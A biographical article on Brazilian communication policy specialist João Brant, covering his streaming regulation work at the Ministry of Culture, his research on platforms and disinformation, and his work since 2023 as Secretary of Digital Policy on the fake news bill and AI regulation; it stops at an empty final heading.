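# João Brant: From Media Activism at Intervozes to Brazil's Secretary of Digital Policy

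## The Ministry of Culture and the streaming bill, 2013–2016

João Brant is a Brazilian specialist in communication policy who became Secretary of Digital Policy in the presidency's communication secretariat in 2023. He helped found Intervozes, a Brazilian collective, legally constituted in 2003, that campaigns for a right to communication. On this view people are entitled to produce and circulate information as well as receive it, and the state must make this possible. Brant stopped coordinating Intervozes in 2012. In 2013 he entered government as a special adviser at São Paulo's municipal culture secretariat. His official CV, gov.br's *Currículo*, dates that job to 2013–2015, while SET's *João Brant*, a profile from Brazil's society of television engineers, gives 2013 and 2014. The end dates probably differ by only a few weeks, because the head of the secretariat, Juca Ferreira, left for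 Brasília around the end of 2014.

Ferreira is a sociologist who spent nine years in exile under the military regime. The presidency confirmed him as minister of culture for Dilma Rousseff's second term on 30 December 2014, according to Congresso em Foco's *Planalto confirma retorno de Juca Ferreira na Cultura*. He took office two days later, according to BMBWF's *Brasilien* (2015), an Austrian government briefing sheet. He had already been minister from 2008 to 2010 under President Lula, and before that the ministry's executive secretary. Brant became executive secretary in 2015.

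Biographies give only the years of Brant's term, 2015 to 2016. He was in post by December 2015, when the Ministério da Cultura's *Plano Nacional de Cultura* (2015), a progress report on the national culture plan, listed him directly under Ferreira. Ferreira's term ended on 11 May 2016, according to iiab.live's *Minister of Culture (Brazil)*, and Brant's probably ended at about the same time.

The executive secretary of a Brazilian ministry is the minister's deputy and runs its administration. The decree in force throughout Brant's term, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Decreto nº 7.743, de 31 de maio de 2012* (2012), lists fourteen duties for the executive secretariat. The secretariat helped the minister supervise the ministry's departments and the agencies tied to it, and one of its units handled staff, budget and accounts. It coordinated copyright policy and the guidelines of Pronac, the federal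 programme of support for culture. With the legal office, it also coordinated studies for draft laws and decrees.

Two bodies under the ministry dealt with film and television: Ancine, the national film agency, which regulates the market, and the Conselho Superior do Cinema, a council where government and industry discuss film policy. Brant's job therefore involved streaming both through legislation and through an agency he helped to supervise. It is less clear how much of the drafting he did. The council's *Ata da Segunda Reunião Ordinária de 2017* (2017) lists a later executive secretary among the government's representatives, so Brant probably had a seat there too.

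### The pay-television law and what it missed

The starting point was Law 12.485 of 2011, which put pay television under a single set of rules. It set quotas for Brazilian and independent productions and limited cross-ownership between the companies that supply the connection and those that make programmes and assemble channels. Revenues differ widely between these two groups, and Intervozes (2017) argued that without the limits, the group with the larger revenues could end up controlling the whole chain. Ancine and the telecommunications agency Anatel shared responsibility for regulation.

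The law seems to have worked for production. In Meio e Mensagem's *Rumo ao topo* (2016), Manoel Rangel, then Ancine's president, credited it with helping to turn Brazil from a country that only consumed audiovisual works into one that made them. Rangel ran the agency that applied the law, so he was hardly neutral, but Brant similarly described production companies that grew up because of it.

The pay-television law came too late. When the bill entered Congress in 2007, Brazil had about 5 million pay-television subscribers. When it became law almost five years later, there were nearly 13 million. Forecasters expected up to 30 million, but viewers went to internet video instead. According to Informe Manaus' *CCT analisa projeto que permite canais de TV por assinatura produzirem conteúdo*, a senator who later reviewed the law concluded that it was already outdated when it passed.

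Ramos and Martins (2022) interviewed Brant about the law and the attempt to extend it in *Caminhos para enfrentar os desafios nas comunicações, com vistas à democratização*. He told them that the government can recognise a new kind of telecommunications service by decree and hand it to Anatel, but each new audiovisual service needs its own statute. Broadcasters had also kept themselves out of every earlier regulatory arrangement, he said, which left Ancine with narrow powers. When streaming took over from cinema, broadcast television, pay television and home video all at once, no regulator could simply extend the existing rules to it.

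In 2015, the ministry and Ancine assumed that streaming needed a new law. At a Senate hearing in 2019, however, Marina Pita of Intervozes argued that the existing pay-TV law covered "conditional access" audiovisual services in general and that its quotas should bind Netflix and Amazon too, Informe Manaus reported. The broadcasters' association Abert said the law did not apply to content distributed online, according to Informe Manaus' *Para debatedores, possíveis mudanças na Lei da TV paga*. Brant, by then a researcher, opposed loosening the ownership limits at the same hearing, a change he said only one American conglomerate, AT&T/Time Warner, was asking for.

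Brant wanted that law to guarantee that Brazilian work would be made and seen, and to give Brazilian producers more bargaining power. A foreign series with a worldwide audience has already recovered its costs elsewhere when it reaches Brazil, so a platform can acquire it cheaply. That low price pushes down what the platform will offer a Brazilian producer, who hasn't already recovered costs in other markets. Rules on contracts and pay were meant to correct this imbalance. Brant described the transition he wanted as a "fade", with obligations moving from pay television to streaming at the same pace as companies and viewers.

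### The film council's draft

The Conselho Superior do Cinema's *Diretrizes para a construção de um marco regulatório do vídeo sob demanda*, a draft resolution dated December 2015, came out of six months of discussions in the council. It defined video on demand as a commercial audiovisual service that offers a catalogue to the public or to subscribers over electronic networks, for viewing at a time of the user's choosing. The service may be funded by subscriptions, single purchases or advertising. The definition also included editorial responsibility, meaning that the provider answers for how it selects, organises and displays the catalogue's contents. This responsibility set the service apart from internet access and from internet applications in general, which already had their own laws.

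The council considered three tools for promoting Brazilian content: requiring a minimum number of Brazilian titles in the catalogue, obliging providers to invest in making or licensing Brazilian works, and obliging them to display those works prominently on the screen. It was willing to combine all three, but cautioned that a catalogue quota should not discourage providers from growing their catalogues. It also wanted contracts to leave independent works free to circulate on other platforms and in other media, and asked that public support for a work help remove contractual barriers to this.

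The most technical proposal concerned Condecine, the levy that finances Brazilian film. Under existing law, a streaming provider owed the levy on every title it offered, whether or not anyone watched it. A small service with a broad catalogue could face a charge disproportionate to its income, and the easiest way to reduce it was to offer fewer films. The council proposed basing the levy on the provider's revenue instead. Companies that bundled streaming with other services would have to account for their streaming income separately.

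Foreign companies would be subject to the same law as Brazilian ones and would have to run their commercial operations from Brazil. To enforce this, the council suggested looking at the national payments system, which handles subscribers' payments. Providers would register with the regulator and report regularly on their catalogues, prices and revenues.

Brant's recollection matches this text well on Brazilian content, fairly well on contracts, and less well on pay. The council protected a producer's freedom to sell a work again, which raises what the work can earn, and wanted compulsory investment, which raises demand. Brant expected the package to lead to fair payment, which is plausible, but the draft set no minimum price or any other rule on what platforms must pay.

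Brant's statement that the council "approved" a pre-proposal in 2015 is defensible, if a little strong. The text is labeled a draft and presented as preliminary, with no claim to represent each member's full view or to close the debate. However, Ancine later treated the council's recommendations as an established position.

### The industry's objections

The council was due to discuss the subject on 16 December 2015. Two weeks earlier, Teletime's *Ancine quer amarrar proposta sobre VOD ainda em 2015* (2015) reported on a seminar where the companies concerned had set out their complaints. José Francisco de Araújo Lima, a director of the Globo media group who represented pay television on the council, said that members had seen PowerPoint presentations but had never really debated a proposal. His account is hard to reconcile with the council's description of a series of debates, although the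 draft's tentative wording suggests he was right that the matter was unsettled.

Rosana Alcântara, a director of Ancine, responded for the government. The agency wanted enough agreement beforehand to keep the bill from spending five years in Congress, as the pay-television law had. She also said that Ancine did not want to copy that law's quotas and preferred licensing quotas or a minimum share of investment. The December draft from the ministry's council nonetheless kept a catalogue quota among its recommendations, partly for symmetry with pay television.

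Alcântara had brought screenshots from Netflix, Google Play and other services to show how little prominence Brazilian titles received. Ana Paula Bialler, a lawyer for Netflix, replied that in many cases an algorithm arranges the screen according to each user's habits. Under the council's definition, a provider is responsible for how it displays its catalogue, and therefore for the algorithm, which partly answers her point. But the council left open how a regulator would measure prominence on a screen that differs for each subscriber, the harder part of her objection. Bialler asked for a minimal, "light touch" law that would not keep new providers out.

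Net, the cable operator behind the on-demand service Now, worried mostly about tax. Gilberto Sotto Mayor, regulatory director of its parent group América Móvil, said that a 28% rise in Condecine in 2015 would already cost the group about R$100 million more a year. Alcântara replied that any economic activity can be taxed, and that the agency meant to charge service providers rather than tax individual titles. This would have helped small providers, but it offered little reassurance to a group the size of América Móvil because the council also wanted to protect the levy's total revenue.

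James Görgen of the Ministry of Communications, who took part in the council, also raised doubts. He pointed out that games, books and music raised the same questions as film, and asked whether regulation might kill innovation in software. Alcântara answered that the law should cover only services whose main purpose is video on demand.

### The bill and the change of government

According to Brant, the council's text led to a bill in 2016, which the Casa Civil, the president's chief-of-staff office, approved. That office vets the executive's bills before they go to Congress, so its approval would have removed the main obstacle within the government. Public consultation was to follow, but then Congress opened the way to Rousseff's impeachment, and the bill went no further.

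The evidence for the Casa Civil's approval is Brant's own account, given six years later. Other records are at least consistent with it. The council had recommended a specific law, and Ancine had said it wanted a proposal ready for Congress. In December 2016, under the new government, Ancine opened its own consultation, which returned to the council's recommendations, as would be expected if the bill based on them had been dropped. The consultation ran until 29 March 2017 and, by Ancine's count, drew 58 comments from 27 participants, including 12 trade bodies.

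Brant told Ramos and Martins that the people who took over in 2016 had no strategy for a Brazilian audiovisual industry and were content to let foreign companies dominate it. That consultation qualifies his judgment, as does Ancine's continued work on the subject, at first still under Rangel. In August 2019 the agency published an impact study, *Vídeo sob demanda*, as groundwork for a future law. But after the 2016 change, the government was no longer ready to put its own bill before Congress. Brant said that, as a result, small producers left the market and large ones became contractors for the platforms.

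The ministry nearly disappeared in May 2016, when Michel Temer became interim president and folded it into the Ministry of Education. On 16 May theatre producers and actors met in Rio de Janeiro and signed an open letter demanding it back. Congresso em Foco's *Secretário de Cultura de Temer participou de ato contra extinção do MinC* reported that Marcelo Calero, a diplomat who was then the city's culture secretary, attended. Two days later the education minister named Calero to head the education ministry's culture division, according to Chagas (2016), *Diplomat takes helm of Brazil Education Ministry culture division*.

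The arrangement lasted about a week. Artists and producers occupied buildings and demonstrated. In *Políticas públicas culturais e democracia*, Duque attributes this reaction to the importance the ministry had gained under Gilberto Gil and Ferreira. Temer restored the ministry, swore in Calero as minister and promised to pay off what he said were R$236 million in debts, according to Congresso em Foco's *Calero assume Ministério da Cultura*. In August a new decree replaced the structure under which Brant had worked.

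President Jair Bolsonaro abolished the ministry again in January 2019, reducing it to a secretariat, according to Brasil de Fato. The ministry returned in 2023 under Margareth Menezes. That August, a working group of the ministry and Ancine issued new recommendations on streaming in the *Relatório Final do GT VoD* (Ministério da Cultura, 2023).

By then the active proposal was a senator's bill, PL 2.331/2022. In August 2026 it was awaiting a final vote back in the Senate after the lower house had changed its levy rates. Senado Notícias' *Conselho aprova recomendações para regulação de plataformas de streaming* (2026) reported that Congress's advisory council on communication wanted to restore the Senate's original scale, with no levy on companies with annual revenue of up to R$4.8 million, 1.5% up to R$96 million, and 3% above that.

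## Research and consulting on internet platforms, 2016–2022

After leaving the ministry, Brant worked for about six years as a researcher and consultant. He focused on foreign internet companies, which the streaming bill had already dealt with. In 2018 he completed a doctorate in political science at the University of São Paulo, which he had begun in 2013.

### Concentration on the internet

From 2016 to 2018, Brant studied concentration in internet services as an associate researcher at OBSERVACOM, according to gov.br. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Media Influence Matrix* (2024) describes OBSERVACOM as a Latin American think tank on the regulation of media, telecommunications and the internet.

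The observatory extended the old debate about concentration in broadcasting to the internet. A few groups dominate traditional media in Latin America, and if the internet had ended that dominance, rules to protect diversity might have lost their purpose. OBSERVACOM's *Concentration, Diversity and Pluralism*, a summary of the research, describes interviews with telecommunications and internet companies, working meetings and interventions in international forums. It concludes that a few transnational corporations had consolidated economic and political power in important parts of the digital economy.

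The summary has no named author, so Brant's contribution to it is unclear. Its interview method was better at finding problems than at measuring them, since interviews don't establish market shares. The meetings were also meant to strengthen ties with digital-rights specialists, so the project was partly coalition building.

In *Internet concentration*, a text for the same observatory, Bandeira and Valente described large international platforms dominating the Brazilian internet, while audiences still clustered on the websites of traditional media groups. This left little room for new voices.

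### UNESCO's internet indicators

In 2018 NIC.br, the non-profit organisation that runs Brazil's ".br" domain, hired Brant to help apply UNESCO's Internet Universality Indicators. These assess whether a country's internet respects human rights, is open, is accessible to all, and lets government, companies, civil society and technical experts take part in governing it. They also cover subjects such as gender, children and security. Of the 303 indicators, 109 form a core set for countries with limited time or money. Brazil was the first country to complete an assessment, according to Cetic.br's *UNESCO publication evaluates Internet development in Brazil based on Universality Indicators* (2020).

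According to UNESCO's *Assessing Internet Development in Brazil* (2019), Brant coordinated the research and took charge of the categories on rights and openness. The team combined surveys, government and industry data, and interviews, and finished most of the work in August 2018.

They found that Brazil had good internet laws but enforced them unevenly, and that access was poor. The Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 law on civil rights online, gave strong protection to free expression and net neutrality. But since 2015 there had been nine court cases seeking to block applications such as WhatsApp and Facebook. Four of the blocks took effect, mostly because companies had not obeyed court orders to hand over data. About 70% of Brazilians used the internet by 2018, with most of the growth coming from mobile connections, but many poor, rural and older people had no access.

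The recommendations included an independent data protection authority. By August 2019 the government had created an authority through an executive order, but had placed it directly under the presidency. Its status could change after two years.

The main problem the assessment identified for online speech was that courts and platforms sometimes restricted it. It recommended that judges not block whole applications and that companies publicise attempts, contrary to the Marco Civil, to hold them liable for users' content. Neither the main findings nor the key recommendations mentioned disinformation. Three years later disinformation was Brant's main subject, and he wanted the state to intervene in how platforms worked. His emphasis had changed considerably, but the two positions are compatible, because a law can regulate a platform's design without making the company liable for each post.

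The favourable verdict on Brazil's internet governance warrants some caution. NIC.br carried out the assessment and also helped fund UNESCO's indicator project. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, whose governance model the report praised, then validated the results. The blunt findings on access and schools suggest that these ties did not soften the whole report.

In 2019 Brant supported the use of the same indicators in Ecuador and Paraguay through the company Usina da Palavra. NIC.br's *Avaliação do Desenvolvimento da Internet no Brasil* (2026) assessed Brazil again with a second generation of the indicators.

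UNESCO was Brant's most frequent client. It also hired him in 2018–2019 to advise the government of the Federal District on the audiovisual economy, and in 2022 to work on social networks for its European office. A faculty profile from Fundação Getulio Vargas also lists the United Nations Development Programme, the Ford Foundation and Global Partners. He named no broadcaster or platform as a client, which supports his claim to independence from the companies he wanted to regulate. But UNESCO and OBSERVACOM had their own positions on internet policy, and probably had little reason to hire someone who rejected them.

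In 2022 Brant also taught on an MBA in applied communication strategies at Fundação Getulio Vargas, a private Brazilian institution of higher education, and became a collaborating professor at its school of communication, media and information.

### Disinformation "wholesale"

Brant founded *desinformante in 2021 and was its general coordinator until 2022. Two organisations, Instituto Cultura e Democracia and Ponteio Comunicação, Informação e Cultura, ran the project. Its website opened on 16 September 2021.

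Brant thought Brazil lacked an organisation that looked at disinformation "wholesale" rather than one false claim at a time, as fact-checkers usually do. This meant looking at who pays for it, how it circulates and what governments and companies could do about it. *Fighting Disinformation in a Structural Way* (Nichols and Grohmann, 2025) reports that staff described the project in the same terms. The project published articles and explanatory videos and made a weekly programme for the radio station of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. By 2023 its subjects included the use of artificial intelligence to produce disinformation.

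In 2022 the project also started the Sala de Articulação contra a Desinformação, a coalition of civil society and academic organisations that drafted joint demands to platforms and authorities. That July the project partnered with the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections. *desinformante opened an election section on its website covering topics of interest to the court, and produced lessons on how to report false content on WhatsApp and Telegram. In September, weeks before the vote, Hendrix (2022) interviewed Brant and one other expert on the subject for *Mitigating Election Disinformation in Brazil*.

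Nichols and Grohmann regard this mix of newsroom and think tank as an innovation. They rely on interviews with six people who worked there, which provide good evidence of how the project operated but weak evidence of whether it reduced disinformation. The staff found the platforms' responses polite but mostly ineffective. Philanthropy funded both the site and the coalition, and the staff worried most about long-term funding.

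The mix also had a drawback for the journalism, because an outlet that works with the electoral court is in a weaker position to criticise it. The same applies to the federal government after Brant joined it, though the study presents his move mainly as a chance for better contact with public authorities.

### The 2022 diagnosis

Brant explained the reasoning behind the project most fully in a 2022 interview with Ramos and Martins in the journal *Eptic*. He began with the period from the end of the Second World War to about 2010, when professional journalism organised public information. Commercial media sought mass audiences and public media served everyone, which encouraged shared standards for handling news. Brant conceded that Brazilian media had conspicuously lacked pluralism and diversity, but argued that outright unreliable information had seldom been a large problem because the system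 counteracted rumour and people's preference for news that confirms their existing beliefs.

Platforms then took over organising information. Brant credited them with a useful service, since the internet had become too large for people to navigate. Smartphones made that service constantly available. Platforms also discovered that they could exploit human psychology to keep people on them longer and make them click, post, tag and share. Each action yields data about the user, which helps the platform make a better choice of what to show next, and this leads to more actions. Brant called this cycle economically virtuous for the companies and socially vicious for everyone else.

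On this account, disinformation is one consequence of a larger change. Platforms reward inflammatory speech with visibility, so anyone who wants a wide audience has a reason to be inflammatory. Hate speech and false claims often spread together. Brant compared the result to Hobbes's state of nature, in which people have no common authority or agreed rules. He admitted using the concept "irresponsibly", but meant that society had abandoned the contract under which it used to inform itself.

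The same reasoning explains Brant's definition of disinformation. He counted people who forward a campaign's messages in good faith as part of the system, because the campaign needs them. English-language researchers often separate disinformation, which someone spreads on purpose, from misinformation, which people pass on in good faith, but Brant did not find the distinction useful for tackling the problem.

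Brant treated broadcasters and platforms as connected. The broadcaster Jovem Pan had wanted a UHF television channel, but the process was difficult, so it built itself up on YouTube instead. It adopted YouTube's way of working, without some of the constraints of broadcasting.

### How well the causal claim holds up

Brant argues that ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform, favours inflammatory content, and favours unreliable content. A large experiment supports only the first two claims. For three months around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But on both platforms they saw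 more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

That result counts against Brant's argument, though less decisively than it seems to. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that Meta, which owns both platforms, had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment. The ranked feed therefore contained unusually little misinformation when the researchers compared it with the alternative. This supports Brant's view that a company can change the overall result by changing its system. The experiment also changed only what some readers saw. Politicians and publishers kept writing for the normal ranking, so the experiment could not test his claim that the ranking changes what they write.

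The theory is harder to apply to messaging applications. A WhatsApp group shows messages in chronological order and does not rank them by engagement, yet Brant described closed networks as a permanent invitation to disinformation. He blamed their anonymity and lack of public scrutiny, a plausible explanation but a different mechanism from the cycle of attention and data.

There are also causes outside the platforms. Martins suggested in the interview that parties, unions and other institutions that once organised public debate had lost importance, and Brant agreed. In an interview carried by Brasil de Fato, the anthropologist Letícia Cesarino traced digital populism in Brazil to both darker values rooted in society and the design of social networks, and said that each fed the other. The evidence best fits a weaker version of Brant's claim, that platform design affects how profitable and visible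 disinformation is but does not create the demand for it.

### What Brant took from the European acts

Ramos asked what two newly approved European Union laws could offer Brazil. One of them, the Digital Markets Act, deals with competition. Brant pointed to the companies that Facebook and Google had bought over the previous decade, which he saw as a constant effort to stop competitors from growing. Ordinary competition law could treat those purchases as legitimate. He wanted sector-specific rules that accounted for control over data and for network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join. Such rules could also pursue democratic aims that competition law leaves out.

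The EU's Digital Services Act deals with how platforms handle content. Brant liked that it started from rights, including free expression, privacy and the protection of children, and tried to reconcile them where they conflict. By his account, the EU first planned to be tougher on disinformation but backed down after academics, NGOs and companies objected strongly during the consultation.

That left systemic risk assessment, which requires the largest platforms to examine the harms that their services as a whole may cause and take steps to reduce them. Brant's reasoning was that if a system produces the same results every day whatever goes into it, the fault is in the system. Removing false posts one by one is then futile, like "drying ice", in the Portuguese expression he used. The company should instead have to show that it is changing how the service works.

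He was unsure whether this would succeed. A regulator could apply the duty strongly or weakly, and much would depend on the balance of power between governments and companies. The US experiment suggests another difficulty. A change in ranking reduced incivility but increased exposure to untrustworthy sources, so a regulator that looked at only one could approve a change that made the other worse.

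Brant nonetheless thought Brazil could benefit as what he called a "free rider". Its data protection law had followed the European one, and companies that had already adapted their products for Europe had less to lose by complying in Brazil. He hoped the new acts would lower resistance in the same way.

### A regulator for Brazil

Brant preferred a single framework for "electronic social communication", a term the Brazilian constitution uses but no one had properly defined. The constitution applies its principles for radio and television to these services. A law based on the term could cover both news and culture, and would not need rewriting for every new service.

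He doubted that Congress would pass anything so broad. It was more realistic to divide the work, as the EU had done, with a streaming law under Ancine and a new body for digital platforms. Creating a new body made some sense because there was no broad communications regulator to take on the platforms.

Another possibility was to turn Anatel, the telecommunications agency, into a regulator for the whole field. The state would then not have to build a new institution. But Brant expected strong opposition from the groups that had formed around the Marco Civil, who feared that Anatel would regulate the internet as rigidly as it did telephones.

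Brazil debated the fake news bill between May 2020 and May 2022, but Brant thought it had not produced a text robust enough for the problem. He blamed politicians for wanting quick and simple answers, and the state for lacking a bold but sober plan. It was also hard to decide where to place a new regulator while Bolsonaro was president. Brant criticised his own side too, saying that the people who worked on communication policy had limited capacity and had failed to recognise how urgent the problem was.

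He also wanted some part of the government to keep an overall view of digital policy and connect the ministries responsible for industry, science, communications, culture and education. Part of its job would be to find ways to use Brazil's data for the country's own development, so that foreign companies were not the only ones to benefit.

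## Secretary of Digital Policy since 2023

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency on 1 January 2023 and signed the decree setting up Brant's future office the same day. Presidência da República's *Decreto 11362* (2023) laid out the structure of SECOM, the presidency's communication secretariat, and made a Secretariat of Digital Policy one of its six main units. The decree took effect on 24 January. By 17 March, Brant was giving interviews as the unit's head.

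### What the secretariat can and cannot do

The decree gives the secretariat nine tasks. It may design and carry out policies on online disinformation and hate speech, children's rights online and media education, working with the ministries concerned. It may propose policies on digital communication services, the field that includes the large platforms, but not carry them out. None of the tasks lets it fine a company or order the removal of a post.

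That left Brant with indirect means, such as the federal government's advertising, which SECOM oversees. In 2023 the secretariat drafted a rule to stop federal advertising money from going to digital media that promote illegal content or disinformation. Brant had already wanted to know who paid for disinformation when he was at *desinformante.

The secretariat also wrote 20 technical notes for the National Attorney's Office for the Defence of Democracy. The office is a unit of government lawyers that acts in and out of court against attacks on democratic institutions and disinformation about public policies, according to Secom's *Brazil asks for more accountability from digital platforms* (2023). The secretariat could not remove posts itself, but its analysis could help a lawyer ask a judge to order their removal.

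The secretariat sits awkwardly inside SECOM, which exists largely to publicise what the government does and has another unit that runs the president's social media accounts. Critics can reasonably ask whether such an office should help decide what counts as disinformation about the government. The secretariat has no power over individual posts, which reduces the danger but does not remove it, since someone still has to judge which websites lose advertising and which claims go to the lawyers.

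### The first year's work

On 27 March 2024 Brant presented the secretariat's work to the Senate. In *Integridade da Informação na agenda do Governo Federal e no G20*, Brant (2024) grouped nearly all of that work under "information integrity", the term the UN and the OECD use for the availability of accurate, consistent and reliable information. He described information integrity as the collective side of freedom of expression and access to information, which is close to the right to communication that Intervozes had campaigned for. He acknowledged that for the moment the term stood for the fight against disinformation and hate speech.

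The wider term has the practical advantage of covering measures that don't require anyone to rule on particular posts, such as teaching people to assess what they read or sustaining local journalism. Much of the first year's work was of this kind.

The main exception was health, where a programme called Saúde com Ciência ("Health with Science") brought together six government bodies, including the health and justice ministries, to counter false claims about vaccination and other health policies. The secretariat also drew up plans to counter disinformation about three other programmes: Desenrola (debt renegotiation), a menstrual health plan, and a unified entrance exam for the civil service.

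The secretariat drafted a national media education strategy after a public consultation that drew more than 400 contributions. It held a first national media education week, which included 403 activities in 24 states and involved over 54,000 students and teachers. Another consultation, on a guide to children's use of screens, drew more than 600 contributions. The secretariat also persuaded the transport companies Uber, 99 and Buser to sign ten commitments on protecting LGBTQIA+ people and to prepare plans for carrying them out.

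Another part of the work concerned public and community broadcasting. The secretariat and EBC, the federal public broadcaster, signed agreements with 32 universities and 16 federal institutes to expand the public network from 41 to as many as 135 FM radio stations and from 72 to 102 television stations. By January 2024 the Ministry of Communications had issued 67 of the new authorisations. The secretariat also helped write a SECOM rule that allowed government advertising on community and university television, and sponsorship of community radio.

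Brazil joined the French-led Partnership for Information and Democracy and signed a declaration on information integrity proposed by Canada and the Netherlands and supported by some 30 countries. It also drafted a similar declaration for the presidents of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. When Brazil chaired the G20 in 2024, Brant's team brought information integrity to the digital economy working group and planned two UNESCO documents on the subject.

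These figures count events, contributions and signatures. They do not measure whether more people got vaccinated or students became better at recognising false claims.

### The case for changing the internet law

The secretariat also coordinated the government's position on PL 2370, a bill on the funding of journalism, and PL 2630/2020, the fake news bill. The fake news bill would have changed a central rule of the Marco Civil, the 2014 internet law. Under that rule, Article 19, a platform was liable for harm from a user's post only if it had disobeyed a specific court order to remove the post.

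Brant thought this gave companies a reason to neglect the public debate they hosted. In a Reuters interview that Latin Times carried in March 2023, he proposed a regulator that would check whether platforms were meeting their obligations, while courts would still rule on individual posts. He called it "very bad" that platforms had no responsibility for content people had paid to promote. He did not explain how the regulator would be organised.

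Eleven days later, on 28 March, he made the case at a Supreme Court hearing on Article 19. He cited a study in which researchers opened TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds and received content promoting suicide and violence within ten minutes. He also cited NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, which had found at least 185 pieces of Facebook content contesting the presidential election result, 151 of which carried no warning. One video, posted five days before the attack on Brasília's government buildings on 8 January 2023, called on people to besiege Congress. Users reported it seven times, and Meta's human reviewers left it up.

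The TikTok study supports Brant's argument best, because the platform itself selected what the accounts saw. The NetLab count has no denominator, so it cannot show how often Facebook failed. The video shows a failure of human moderation. A better ranking system would not have prevented it, but a legal duty to handle reports carefully might have.

The UNESCO assessment he coordinated in 2018 had warned against holding companies liable for users' content. Brant now wanted Article 19 revised, but Secom also reported that he opposed full strict liability, which would make platforms liable for harmful posts even when they were not at fault. He said that treating everything users write as the platform's own editorial content would harm free expression and access to information.

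### How the fake news bill would have worked

The version of the bill that Brant presented to the Senate in 2024 followed the same middle course. It gave platforms subsidiary liability for advertisements and boosted posts, meaning that the platform answers only if the advertiser does not. The bill tied this to an up-to-date public library of advertisements, presumably so that an injured person could find out who had paid.

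For everything else, the bill regulated how platforms behaved. They would have to report on the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms, and on what they were doing to reduce them, much as in the EU. They would have to disclose more about how their systems worked and how they applied their own rules and the law. They would also have a duty of care, an obligation to act diligently and systematically against certain kinds of illegal content: crimes against the democratic state, terrorism, encouragement of suicide or self-harm, crimes against children, racism, violence against women, breaches of health regulations and the mutilation of animals.

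Suppose someone sells an illegal "cure" for dengue on a social network and a buyer falls ill. If the seller paid to promote the post, the buyer could seek compensation from the seller and, failing that, from the platform. If the seller posted it without paying for promotion, the platform would not owe compensation merely because the post had appeared. But it would have to show that it dealt diligently with illegal health products in general, and if its recommendations kept spreading such posts, it would have to report and reduce that risk.

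The duty of care would not apply to a post that sells nothing and only makes the false claim that dengue is harmless, if the claim breaks no law. The bill left such disinformation to the risk reports and to a code of conduct, which the companies would write under guidelines from the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee. According to Brant, no government body would decide on individual pieces of content.

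The bill also covered messaging apps, where Brant's argument about ranking had always been weakest. It would let investigators identify the first account that users reported for sending a given message. Platforms would keep removed content so courts could use it as evidence.

Brant told the senators that the duty of care did not change what Brazilian law permits. Yet his presentation also listed a new criminal offence, meant to allow investigations of networks that spread disinformation. Both can be true if he was referring only to the duty of care, but the bill as a whole did extend the criminal law. The new offence deserved more scrutiny than the risk reports, because a badly drafted offence can put a speaker in prison, which is more serious than what a bad risk report costs a company.

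### Why the bill stalled

The Chamber of Deputies was due to vote on the bill on 2 May 2023. Its rapporteur, Orlando Silva, asked for a postponement that day because he was not sure of a majority, and the vote never took place.

The platforms campaigned hard against the bill. Google linked from its Brazilian search page to a text arguing that the bill could increase confusion about what was true and false, and a week after the postponement Telegram sent its users a message against the bill. Bolsonaro's allies called it the "censorship bill". Some free-expression groups supported regulation but objected to a clause that extended lawmakers' immunity to their social media posts, which would have protected some of the most influential sources of false claims.

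Brant answered the charge of censorship by pointing to the division of labour he had described in March, in which no state official would rule on posts. This addresses the fear of a government censor fairly well, but it does less to address the fear that companies will remove lawful posts to be safe, since a platform that must prove its diligence gains little by leaving a doubtful post up. The transparency rules would have helped only if companies had to report wrongful removals as carefully as harmful posts they had missed.

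Fear of a censor also led Silva to drop the planned supervisory body from the text shortly before the vote, so that the bill would pass more easily. Brant's summary a year later set out the companies' duties but named no public authority to check whether they had met them. Without one, a risk report could easily become a formality, a problem Brant had anticipated in 2022.

In *Soberania digital vai muito além da agenda regulatória*, a review of the government's term published on 20 September 2026, Bitencourt (2026) reported that the bill had failed in the government's first year amid resistance from the large technology companies and the opposition. Brant still listed it among the bills for discussion in 2024. But in April 2024 the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, announced a working group to write a new text, which in effect abandoned Silva's version. The resistance explains much of the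 failure, but the government also never assembled a secure majority for a long and complicated bill.

### Artificial intelligence

Brant's approach to AI reflected the same concern with public information. In his March 2024 presentation, he told the senators that existing instruments were inadequate and that generative AI "exponentially" increased the scale of the disinformation problem, though he gave no measurements. Such an increase is plausible for the production of disinformation, because a convincing fake now takes little skill or money to make, but he had earlier said that the spread of a false claim depends mostly on how platforms distribute it.

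Brant saw an opportunity in PL 2338/2023, a proposed general law on artificial intelligence. He wanted the bill to include information integrity among its principles and to recognise that AI poses a significant risk to democracy and to individual and collective rights. He also wanted it to counter the use of synthetic media for political manipulation and financial fraud, and to provide for a suitable public institution to handle the problem. He thought regulation would not be enough without education and other public policies.

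He proposed labels, watermarks and provenance records, among other tools. A watermark is a signal that the AI system embeds in what it generates, while a provenance record documents where a file came from and how someone changed it. Both work best when the system's maker cooperates. A deceptive campaign can choose a system without watermarks, and a genuine photograph with a false caption would pass either check. Labels also deal with one item at a time, the approach Brant had criticised in fact-checking. They fit his argument better if the law makes the AI company or the platform responsible for applying them everywhere.

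He also raised AI's economic effect on the people and companies that produce content. He did not explain the harm or propose a remedy in his slides, but the usual concern is that AI systems learn from journalism and then answer readers' questions without sending those readers to the publisher. This concern resembles his argument about streaming and the weak bargaining power of Brazilian producers.

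The presentation was about information integrity, so its omission of wider AI risks, such as people losing control of advanced systems or using them to build weapons, is only weak evidence of Brant's views on those risks.

The Senate passed the AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber has been slow. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his text, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first, since it would have to consider any changes the Chamber made. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

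### The 2026 review

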